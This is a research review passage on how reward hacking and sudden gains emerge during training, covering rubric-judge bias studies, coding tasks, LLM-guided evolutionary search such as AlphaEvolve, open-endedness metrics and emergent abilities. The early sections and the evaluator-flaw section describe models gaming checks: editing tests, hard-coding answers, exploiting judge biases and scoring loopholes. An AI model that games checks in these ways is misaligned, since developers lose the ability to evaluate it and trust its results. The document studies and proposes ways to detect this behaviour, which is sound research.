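For open-ended tasks such as giving health advice, developers often train a language model on scores from a second model, the *judge*, which grades each answer against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The judge may have preferences that have nothing to do with quality, such as a liking for answers that praise themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one such bias at a time. The reward used in training was

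proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean reward is the ordinary judge's score, and the bonus is 1 if the answer has the favoured feature and 0 otherwise. The average difference between the proxy and clean rewards is then half the share of answers that earn the bonus.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which, after light smoothing, the gap between proxy and clean reward reaches a threshold and the shortcut appears in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers. The shortcut's presence alone would not be enough, because some favoured words also turn up in ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues tried gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with minimum shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common of the 12 resulting dates as the onset and reported the full range. A gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers already earn the bonus, so this method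 confirms that hacking is under way but cannot give early warning of it.

A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (health questions), with four biases each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task set and bias.

| Tasks | What the planted bias favours | Onset (step) | Range over 12 thresholds | Odds ratio |
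|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone, such as kindly closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Onset varied sevenfold, even though every bias offered the same bonus. Wang and colleagues link the timing to the odds ratio in the last column, which they calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that the favoured feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. Such a feature spreads along with the good answers, whereas self-praise was more common in poor answers (a ratio below 1) and spread later.

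This ratio could give early warning, with a lead time of eight steps in the earliest case and more than 400 in the latest. However, calculating it requires a clean score and knowing which bias to look for. The pattern also rests on six runs, so chance may account for some of the differences.

A shortcut that is hard for the model to carry out seems to spread gradually, even if it earns as much reward as the others. In five of the six runs, the rate of shortcut use rose by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the fixed structure, which also had by far the widest range of possible onset dates. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%.

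The size of the bonus made little difference to this speed. With the fixed structure, the shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. If the odds of the shortcut simply grew in proportion to the extra reward, a larger bonus would have made it spread faster. The training method, GRPO, may explain why it didn't. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and measures each one's advantage in standard deviations. If the bonus is the main difference between the answers, doubling it also doubles the standard deviation, and the learning signal stays the same.

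Five of the researchers checked whether people could recognise the shortcuts consistently. Each labelled the same 120 answers from four of the runs as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without knowing the training step, the reward or the others' labels. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least four agreed on 101. On 34 of the 35 answers where they weren't unanimous, they disagreed only between neighbouring labels. This is good evidence that people who know what to look for can see the shortcuts. But the labellers had all worked on the study, and their agreement doesn't show that the onset dates are right.

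Wang and colleagues also built a software agent that looked for the onset of hacking in saved training logs without access to the clean reward. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 checkpoints raised no alarm in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison could not measure a false-alarm rate.

The clean score also has limits, because it comes from another language model with its own biases. Independent tests partly support it. On a separate instruction-following test, the VerInstruct model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3%, while the three that had learned to hack scored between 23.7% and 27.3%, below their starting score of 31.7%.

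### Coding tasks with an exact check

In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, and a test program checked the result. The model could edit both the problem and the test. The proxy reward was whether the test passed, and the true reward was whether the expression was correct under the original problem, which the researchers could check exactly without a judge.

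Of eight models trained this way, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the task. Before repeating the reinforcement learning with those six, Khalifa and colleagues trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. Fewer than 200 of these examples, roughly 1.2%, happened to contain cheating. All the models started the reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero, but most learned to cheat within 100 steps, and two reached peaks of 80–90%. One large model, Llama 3.1 8B, almost never cheated even after training on the examples.

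Khalifa and colleagues also tested three small models, fixing the number of examples at 2,000 and varying the share that contained cheating. Models that had seen 10% or 20% began to cheat earlier than those that had seen 5%. One would expect this if preliminary training makes a behaviour less rare at the start and reinforcement learning then makes it much more common. Testing each model before reinforcement learning would have found almost no cheating, either in the models that later cheated or in the one that never did.

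Cheating can become less common before it takes over. In Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small language models trained on programming problems and could rewrite the tests. For roughly the first 10 steps they tried to cheat and failed. Between about steps 10 and 25 they went back to honest solutions, most of which failed because the problems were hard. From about step 25 they cheated with a different method, which worked and came to dominate training.

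An evaluator who counted only successful cheating would have seen none until the takeover. Attempts to cheat were visible early, but they were declining just before the takeover. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what the tests would accept. Another possibility is that the method that worked was there all along but took longer to become common.

In the largest set of runs, *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models 325 times on programming problems with one of two planted loopholes. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks, which is later than onset under Wang and colleagues' definition. Onset varied between repeated runs of the same setup. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner, which complicates the link between starting rate and onset in Khalifa's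 experiment. How often a model trains on each problem, and in what order, could matter more than its starting rate.

Two of Deng and colleagues' findings fit the idea that a search must first find an exploit by chance. Hacking tended to start earlier when more answers were sampled per problem, as it would if each extra answer were another chance to find the loophole. It also tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues think this is because hard problems then come late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. In one of their setups, the most common shortcut early on was an incorrect solution that happened to pass the visible tests. Blatant hard-coding of the expected answers was much rarer at first but eventually dominated, so a forecast based on the most frequent early failures would have been wrong. Deng and colleagues also use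 the runs to forecast, before training begins, when hacking will start.

Reports from real training describe similar problems. Khalifa and colleagues note that other researchers have documented the same kind of test tampering in production systems. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

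The studies of rubric-based training and of the arithmetic task both report how many of their setups produced no hacking, which the collected anecdotes do not. But the researchers created the loopholes themselves, so the results show how quickly hacking spreads when a loophole exists, not how often an ordinary training environment contains one. The gap between proxy and clean reward is also hard to measure outside the laboratory, because developers use a proxy when the real goal is impractical to check. They could still regularly check a small random sample of answers, by hand or with hidden tests, and see whether that score rises with the reward.

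## Logs of evolutionary search guided by language models

In some evolutionary searches, a language model replaces random mutation. The candidates are often computer programs, and a log can store each one with its score, giving a fuller record than a self-play run or an evolution experiment with bacteria. Researchers usually summarise the log as a *best-so-far curve*, which plots the highest score found up to each point. This curve can only stay flat or step up, so it shows plateaus and sudden rises even when nothing unusual is happening in the search.

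The best-known systems of this type are FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describe how it works. The user supplies a few simple programs and an *evaluator*, a piece of code that runs any program and scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

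1. It picks some of the better-scoring programs from its store.
2. It shows them to a language model, along with any advice from the user, and the model writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The new programs join the store, where the high scorers are the likeliest parents of the next batch.

Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. A conventional search would start from a random network and add or remove one link at a time. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead change a program that writes out a network. Georgiev and colleagues argue that the best networks often have short descriptions as code, while the many mediocre networks where a conventional search gets stuck may not.

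A call to a language model is slower and more expensive than testing a network. For most problems, the researchers therefore used *search mode*, in which each program is a search procedure. It receives the best solution found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. One call to the model can then lead to millions of quick trials, and several programs in sequence often produce the final solution.

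FunSearch altered a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can alter files of hundreds of lines in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples because it uses stronger models.

### Steps in a published record

Georgiev and colleagues report the main steps of one search for a function whose *convolution* with itself resembles a flat-topped block as closely as possible. Convolution blends a function with shifted copies of itself. The score cannot exceed 1.

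| Source of the result | Best score |
|---|---|
| Earlier mathematical work | 0.88922 |
| AlphaEvolve, quick experiment | 0.8962 |
| Separate work by Boyer and Li | 0.901564 |
| AlphaEvolve, longer run | 0.961 |

Boyer and Li had used gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. After seeing their result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. Within a few hours its programs were also using gradient-based methods, and several hours later, with some extra techniques, the score reached 0.961. This second gain was about nine times as large as the first and came with a clear change of method.

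The method may not explain the whole gain, because the final function had 50,000 flat pieces and the researchers expect more pieces to raise the score again. They report only the scores in the table, so the last rise could have been one large step or dozens of small ones.

Another search looked for a set of whole numbers with many different differences and few different sums. A set of 2,003 numbers raised the best known bound from 1.14465 to 1.1479, and a longer run raised it to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. The second gain was also larger than the first, but here the second set may be the same idea on a larger scale, since Georgiev and colleagues call it "related" to the first.

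A plateau doesn't show how much is left to find either. One problem is to find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s that stays balanced in a particular sense. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. A new run, in which the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try, reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

### What luck alone produces

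Suppose that each program's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, as if the language model learned nothing from earlier programs. If there are no ties, the latest of n draws is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it is the best so far with probability 1/n. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of *records*, or new best scores, counting the first draw:

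1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

This comes to about 7.5 records in 1,000 draws and about 14.4 in a million. The formula is the same for any distribution of scores.

Records become rarer as the number of draws grows, but they never stop. After n draws, the chance of another record in the next m draws is m/(n + m). After 1,000 draws, the chance of a new record is one in three over the next 500 draws and one in two over the next 1,000.

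The best of all the draws is equally likely to come at any point, so the last improvement falls in the final tenth of the run in one run out of ten. The longest plateau takes up about 62% of a long run on average. A graph that stays flat for most of a run and then jumps near the end is therefore not evidence of a breakthrough by itself.

The size of the steps depends on the distribution of scores. If scores are spread evenly up to a ceiling, each record closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling on average, so the steps shrink. Other distributions have no ceiling and occasionally produce extreme scores. If doubling a score halves the chance of reaching it, one record in ten will be more than ten times the previous one.

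Scoring rules can also create steps. Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They scored each arrangement by the distances between the cylinders rather than by the number of touching cylinders, which would have risen only in whole numbers. The search was faster and more successful with the distance score. The same search could look abrupt or gradual depending on the evaluator, much as the choice of score affects how sudden a language model's new ability appears.

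Counting records, meaning new best scores, is a better way to test whether progress is due to luck than judging the shape of the curve. Independent draws produce an average of about 0.69 records each time the number of draws doubles. A search that builds on its successes should produce more, at least until it runs out of improvements. One run is rarely enough to tell, because the number of records in 1,000 independent draws has a standard deviation of about 2.4. With 40 runs, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.4.

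### How real searches compare with luck

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded searches by 15 language models on eight tasks, such as finding short routes between cities and writing rules for packing items into bins. They ran each model twice on each task. Each search lasted 30 generations, usually with 10 new solutions per generation. They define a breakthrough as any improvement on the best score so far, and a search's breakthrough rate as how often its generations produce one. A small improvement found by chance therefore counts as much as a new method.

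Breakthroughs in the logs came mostly in early generations, but chance alone would also produce this pattern. If draws are independent and generations are equal in size, generation t has a 1/t chance of containing a new record. A 30-generation search would then average about four record-setting generations, with 73% of them in the first ten.

The breakthrough rate also explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the models' ability to solve the task without a search. This result is harder to put down to luck. If the draws were independent, a better model would reach higher scores but would not set more records, because the expected number of records is the same for every distribution. The result therefore suggests that the successful searches built on their earlier solutions.

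A partial alternative explanation is that all the models started from the same set of solutions for each task. A model that could rarely beat those solutions would have few breakthroughs and a low final score, even if its draws were independent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that good searches make frequent small gains, while weaker ones have occasional breakthroughs and then stagnate. Their evidence that the gains are frequent is stronger than their evidence that the gains are small, because the breakthrough rate doesn't measure the size of an improvement. They also measured the refinement rate, which is how often a new solution beat the earlier ones in the model's prompt. The refinement rate predicted the final score well, and once they accounted for it, how different a solution was from its parents no longer mattered.

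To test whether refinement causes better results, the researchers replaced some of the proposals with those of a second model, which was about as good at solving the task directly but worse at refining solutions. As the second model's share grew, the final scores fell steadily on the route and packing tasks, and less consistently when the task was to improve prompts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but they point out that changing the model could also change other things, such as how it reasons or explores.

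Early scores predicted final scores poorly. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average after one generation, 56.9 on a scale that combines the tasks, and finished at 75.3. A 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral rose from 51.0 to 81.6, the highest final average. All the models date from roughly the time of GPT-4o, and two repeats per combination are too few to show how much the results depend on chance.

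Zhang and colleagues also found that solutions unlike any earlier ones were linked to breakthroughs mainly when the current solutions were concentrated in one region of the search space. This pattern held when they predicted breakthroughs one generation ahead. The combination of novelty and concentration could therefore be an early sign of improvement, though only of improvement in general, and a statistically significant link doesn't show how many of the warnings would be false alarms.

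### Forty runs of the same search

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied how much the results of such searches depend on the number of runs. They compared three search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks, with the same language model and evaluators throughout. They ran 40 seeds for 200 iterations for each strategy on each task, then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of seeds and any stopping point.

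The ranking of the strategies changed with the number of seeds. These are the results for Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud servers cheaply, with scores multiplied by 1,000:

| Strategy | Expected score, one seed | Best of 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranked last with one seed and first with 40. Its best run scored 53% more than its average run, compared with 6% for AdaEvolve, so a single EvoX curve is a poor guide to what the strategy can do. Oved and colleagues note that researchers usually rank methods using one seed, sometimes up to three.

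The logs also show that it is hard to decide whether to wait out a plateau or start again. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with the full budget when each seed was stopped after 60 iterations. With a tenth of the budget, EvoX did best with four seeds of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22. Oved and colleagues say that predicting the best split between seeds and iterations without first running the full set of experiments remains an open question.

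The most direct test of whether evolution adds anything would be to compare it with the same number of independent attempts by the same model. Oved and colleagues plot such a baseline for reference but leave it out of their comparison of strategies. They cite *Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution* (Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal, 2026). If simple baselines can compete, researchers need to rule out luck before they credit a step in the curve to evolution.

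### When the step is a flaw in the evaluator

The biggest jump in Oved and colleagues' results came from a program that exploited a flaw in the evaluator, much as agents exploit flaws in simulators and reward functions. The task was to order 100 database transactions so that the batch would finish quickly. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all 100 were included. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

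Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds did this, so someone who ran three seeds would have missed the exploit about 85% of the time. The exploit also distorted the average score per seed, which was 4,766 for AdaEvolve and 4,255 for EvoX. If the two seeds with the exploit each scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. The problem with OpenEvolve's best program was less obvious, because the program dropped about 45 transactions from one of three workloads and completed the other two. A reader could easily mistake its score of 4,973 for an ordinary improvement on EvoX's 4,386, which came from complete schedules.

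Georgiev and colleagues describe similar problems with AlphaEvolve. In their first experiment, the evaluator estimated areas under curves numerically, and the search always ended with very irregular functions for which the estimate was badly wrong, giving impossibly high scores. They later had better results on related problems by allowing only functions made of flat steps of fixed width.

A subtler flaw appeared in a problem about how few triangles a network can contain for a given density of links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted as points and joined with straight lines. The score was the area under the lines, and smaller was better. The true lower limit bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line there passes below it, through values that no network can reach. The search found points whose connecting lines gave an area smaller than the proven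 minimum. When the researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound that is valid between the points, the search converged on the correct answer.

The researchers recognised the error because mathematicians had already solved the problem. An open problem has no proven minimum to compare with, so the evaluator has to be stricter. For some problems, they weighed a fast evaluator that could make rounding errors against a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they rechecked the finished solutions at a finer resolution than the search had used.

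A surprising score can also be correct. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the researchers believed was the complete answer. When they examined its polynomials, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the roots must add to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### Telling a new idea from a lucky draw

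Once a stricter evaluator has confirmed a step, the next task is to compare the programs before and after it. If only a few constants have changed, or the new program is the old one given more time, there may be no new idea to explain. A switch to gradient-based methods, by contrast, is visible in the code.

Search mode complicates this comparison because each program starts from the best solution so far. A mediocre program may set a record by making the last small improvement to a solution that others have nearly finished. A fair test would give the old and new programs the same starting solution and the same time, and run each many times. If the old program sometimes reaches the new score, the step was at least partly luck.

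A method that is new to the search may also be one that mathematicians already know. In a problem about sets of numbers with few different sums and products, AlphaEvolve found sets that slightly beat the expected limit. Analysis showed that its program was similar to a known construction. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from testing fairly small sets and would disappear for very large ones.

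Researchers can test how much the step depended on chance by restarting the search from the programs stored just before it, as Blount's group did with frozen bacteria, and counting how many restarts make the same change. If most do, the earlier programs had already made the step likely. If none of 20 restarts does, the chance per restart is probably below about 14%. Restarting from earlier points as well would show when the change became likely, which a forecaster would need to know.

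This works only if the log contains enough of the search's history. Zhang and colleagues kept at most 40 solutions in the active population of each search and dropped the weakest, but they saved the full histories separately. A method that later succeeds may first appear in a program that scores badly. If the log includes only the best programs, nobody can tell how long the method was present before it succeeded.

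## Measures of open-endedness and what they leave out

A best-so-far curve shows how good a search's results are, but not how much they differ from earlier ones. Open-ended systems are meant mainly to produce such differences, and researchers have been trying to measure them since the early 1990s. Every measure they have proposed requires someone to decide beforehand which differences count.

### Counting what survives

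Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed *evolutionary activity statistics* in 1992, on the idea that an innovation matters if it lasts. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give every component of an evolving system a counter, which goes up by one for each time step in which the component exists. A component can be a genotype (one particular genetic sequence) or something larger, such as a family of species. At each moment they calculate three numbers:

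diversity = number of components present

mean activity = sum of their counters / diversity

new activity = sum of the counters that lie between a₀ and a₁ / diversity

The values a₀ and a₁ mark a narrow band around the age at which a component has probably survived because it is useful. To find this age, the researchers run a *neutral shadow* alongside the real run. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but picks at random which individual reproduces or dies. The band surrounds the age at which a counter is equally likely to belong to either run. The researchers also subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's, which leaves only the survival that isn't due to chance.

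Bedau and colleagues applied the method to Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, and to two databases of fossil families. Diversity in Echo stayed within limits at every setting they tried, while diversity in the fossil record kept growing. But that growth need not mean new kinds of life. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, and Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, estimates that splitting a supercontinent into six isolated pieces would by itself raise diversity about 3.5-fold.

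Activity rises when components survive, even if they never change. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that mean activity will rise forever if selection preserves a single component unchanged. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which describes a simulation of lifelike moving patterns, therefore adds a second version of the measure, in which a component gains activity only while its share of the population is growing.

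Activity statistics also register new genotypes late. In one Echo run of 5 million time steps, a new genotype had to survive for 170,000 steps before it counted as new activity, and it then counted no more than any other survivor. In Avida, the first program to perform EQU would have counted as one more genotype, like a program that copied itself slightly faster. The statistics cannot directly register a new kind of component, which Bedau and colleagues call the "emergence" problem. They expect a major innovation to show up at other levels anyway, as the origin of multicellular life would in a count of cell types, although the statistics would not identify the innovation.

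Dolson and colleagues replaced the shadow run with a simpler filter, since a shadow is hard to build for many systems. A component passes the filter if it still has descendants t generations later. They also reduce each genome to its *informative sites*, the positions whose removal lowers fitness. They then calculate four measures:

- *Change*: how many components pass the filter now but did not at the previous check.
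- *Novelty*: how many pass now and have never passed before.
- *Complexity*: the largest number of informative sites in any component that passes.
- *Ecology*: the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share of those that pass.

The ecology measure is highest when many types are about equally common, so a rare new type hardly affects it. A type that makes up 1% of a population alongside one established type gives 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit when each makes up half. EQU would raise the complexity measure only modestly. Most of the instructions that EQU needed in the traced Avida run also served simpler operations, so it added only 13 informative sites. A shortcut that let a program drop most of its code would lower complexity.

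The measures behaved as Dolson and colleagues expected in their tests. Penalising organisms for resembling one another raised change but not novelty, probably because the populations kept returning to old genomes. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) objects that some of the measures make sense only in Avida. This seems too strong, because Dolson and colleagues also ran all four on a much simpler model whose genomes are strings of bits. But the measures do depend on the filter. In most tests t equalled the population size, so in Avida the measures did not register an innovation until at least 500 generations after it appeared.

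### Filling cells and solving courses

MAP-Elites, a search algorithm by Mouret and Clune, sorts solutions into a grid according to features that the user chooses, and keeps only the best solution for each cell. Its standard measure is coverage:

coverage = filled cells / cells that could be filled

Coverage is the number of cells a run fills divided by the number that can be filled, but for most problems nobody knows the second number. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) instead uses the number of cells filled by any run of any method, so a run's coverage can fall later as other runs fill new cells. A run that fills 40 of 50 known cells has 80% coverage, which drops to 67% once other runs have filled ten more. Precision is the average, over the cells a run fills, of its best score in each cell divided by the best score known for that cell. Many researchers also report a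 *quality-diversity score*, the sum of the best scores in all the filled cells, which rises when a run fills a cell or improves one.

Suppose someone searches for walking robot designs, sorts them into a grid of nine cells, three weights by three heights, and scores each robot by how many metres it travels. The search has filled six cells, and their scores add up to 60. The best light, short robot walks 12 metres.

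| New robot | Coverage | Quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 6/9 | 60 |
| Heavier walker, 5 metres, in an empty cell | 7/9 | 65 |
| Light, short robot that rolls, 11 metres | 6/9 | 60 |
| Light, short robot that rolls, 13 metres | 6/9 | 61 |

The heavier walker is the least interesting newcomer but raises both measures the most. The algorithm discards the slower roller because the walker already in its cell has a higher score. The faster roller replaces that walker, but this adds one point, the same as if the old walker had gone a metre further. A third feature, such as how much the body rotates, would have given the roller its own cell, but the designer would have had to think of rolling in advance.

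Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, count challenges instead of cells. POET generates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. The measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers the run had produced up to then, and if some walker eventually solved it. Trivial and impossible courses therefore don't raise the count.

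Over five runs, the original POET's median count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's was still rising at 60,000. The count shows whether a system has run out of challenges, which a walker's score on a fixed course would not. But every course adds one to the count, whether walkers can solve it with a slightly longer stride or have to learn to brace for a fall. It also doesn't change if a walker finds a new way across an old course.

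### Surprise and resemblance

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* defines open-endedness through an observer, who watches a sequence of artifacts, such as successive versions of an agent, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error on artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions on the expected error:

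- *Novelty*: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ that is harder to predict, so E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability*: seeing more of the history always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because its output gets no harder to predict once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

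These conditions cover an endless sequence, so no finite run can show that a system meets them. In the paper, each system therefore has a time horizon. DeepMind's AdA agent, which learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training, so its horizon is about a month. Under the learnability condition, a sudden change counts against a system if nothing in the history would have helped the observer predict it, even though the change is novel.

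The error measure determines what the observer overlooks. An observer who predicts only win rates would see nothing new if an agent replaced its strategy with a different one of equal strength. The new strategy would probably not count as open-ended learning under the definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), which requires an agent to keep acquiring useful information that keeps improving its performance.

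Other researchers use a pretrained neural network as the observer. The network turns each image or text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items get similar lists. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a simulation by comparing its current frame with all the earlier ones:

open-endedness score = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier frame

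The score rises when the simulation looks unlike anything it has shown before. The reported differences are small. Two ways of steering the simulation had average scores of 0.052 and 0.049, little more than one standard deviation apart. Changes that aren't visible in the picture don't affect the score. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, learned to recognise a test and stop replicating during it, but they could have looked the same as before.

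### Features chosen in advance

All these measures are based on differences in features chosen before the run, whether genotypes, the axes of a grid, an error measure or the output of a frozen network. They rise when a new variant changes one of these features. A new kind of solution often differs in some respect that nobody included, so it is counted as another variant or not at all.

OpenEvolve, one of the code-searching systems that Oved and colleagues compared, has a particularly crude example. *CURIO* (2026) gives its formula for the difference between two programs:

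difference = 0.1 × gap in length + 10 × gap in line breaks + 0.5 × number of characters that appear in only one of them

Adding 20 blank lines to a program produces a difference of 202. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign may produce a difference of zero if both signs appear elsewhere in both programs, even though the new program may behave entirely differently.

Under the observer definition, the observer must fix the features in advance, choosing the error measure without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore what the system makes and find novelty in things of its own invention. But the rule also prevents the observer from adding a feature after seeing something unexpected.

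One reply is that the features can be learned, or can grow as the run goes on. Enhanced POET is the best test of this idea. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which introduced the original system, measured a course's novelty by its distance from the five most similar courses, using hand-picked settings such as the roughness of the ground and the height of stumps. Enhanced POET instead describes a course by how all the walkers in the run rank on it. Suppose five walkers have ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and one, which walks with a raised leg, comes last on flat ground because it wastes energy. On a course with stumps it comes first, and the other four each drop a place. The distance between the two courses is then √(1² + 4 × 0.25²), or about 1.12. Every new walker adds another number to the description, so the feature space grows with the run.

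On the original kind of course, this method produced the same variety as the hand-picked settings and needed 82.4% more computation. It therefore detected nothing beyond what a person had already thought to measure, although matching features designed for that one task is a good result for a general method. Its advantage was on courses from a new generator, which Wang and colleagues introduced to draw terrain of almost any shape and for which there was no obvious list of features. The count of solved courses then kept rising, but they had changed the generator, the novelty measure and the rule for moving walkers between courses all at once. They attribute the original plateau to the limited generator, so the rise is weak evidence for the novelty measure alone.

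The method also distinguishes courses only by how existing walkers rank on them. If a new type of obstacle slows every walker without changing their order, the distance between the courses with and without it is zero.

The evidence on pretrained embeddings is mixed. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) tested novelty measures on scientific papers and found that embeddings and simple word-based measures detected copies and paraphrases well, often better than systems that asked a language model to judge. The hardest test was subsumption, where one idea already contains another. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) avoids comparing ideas written by different families of language model, because the distance between their embeddings usually depends more on the models than on the ideas.

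*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measures novelty by having a language model list the algorithmic concepts in each attempt at a machine-learning task, then calculating the share that appeared in no earlier attempt. The list of concepts grows during the run, so a new method can count as new even if its code resembles earlier code. The measure still depends on the language model recognising the method and giving it a separate name.

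### Different measures on the same runs

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that the measures disagree. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) removed the fitness function from an evolutionary simulation and ran it 12 times for 10,000 generations. Evolution stayed active in seven runs, which Sharma defined as a median of at least 10% of genetic changes lasting more than 500 generations, but the organisms' complexity levelled off in all seven. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents wrote texts and could build on one another's work. Two of the conditions with more novel texts had lower complexity scores (0.63 with abundant resources and 0.60 when agents were charged for writing) than the condition in which agents were told to be creative (0.73). Agents in the high-novelty conditions mostly wrote texts that nobody developed further.

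Dolson and colleagues had found a similar split in Avida, where complexity kept rising while novelty slowly declined in the environment that rewarded logic operations. Some newer measures have not been compared in this way. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) criticises neural-network measures as impossible to interpret, but leaves a quantitative comparison with them to later work.

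Evidence that any measure rises before an innovation, or even at the same time, is harder still to find. Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Many Worlds*, come closest to providing it. They evolved populations of simulated worlds in which small neural networks compete for territory, and scored each world by adding two measures. The first compares 14 or more statistics, such as how much territory each network holds, with those of past worlds. These statistics don't capture shape, arrangement or colour, so the second measure uses a pretrained vision network to compare the world's appearance with that of the others in the current population.

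They plot this score next to images from the highest-scoring world. They also show three named behaviours, at iterations 20, 125 and 370, but these come from worlds with three competing networks, while the plotted curve is for worlds with seven. Because the score decides which worlds survive, the images show what it selected and are not an independent record of when something new appeared. A successful innovation can also lower the score, because the score's visual part is a world's median distance from the others, which shrinks once most worlds look alike.

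Testing whether these measures change before an innovation would require knowing when the innovation appeared, calculating several measures throughout each run, and including some runs in which it never appeared. Dolson and colleagues' version of Avida already calculates all four of their measures and includes an environment that rewards EQU. Someone would only have to record when an organism in each run first performed EQU, then check whether any of the four measures had changed beforehand and how often they changed without EQU following.

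## Emergent abilities: re-analysis of benchmark results

The best-known debate about sudden change in language models also centres on the choice of measure. The two sides mostly accept the same test scores but disagree about whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring. The debate is mostly about model size rather than training time.

### The claim

On the graphs that Wei and colleagues use as evidence for emergent abilities, those that only larger models have, scores stay close to guessing until the models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. They conclude that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the scores of the smaller models. Their list has 137 such abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. These are some of their main examples:

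| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appears (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
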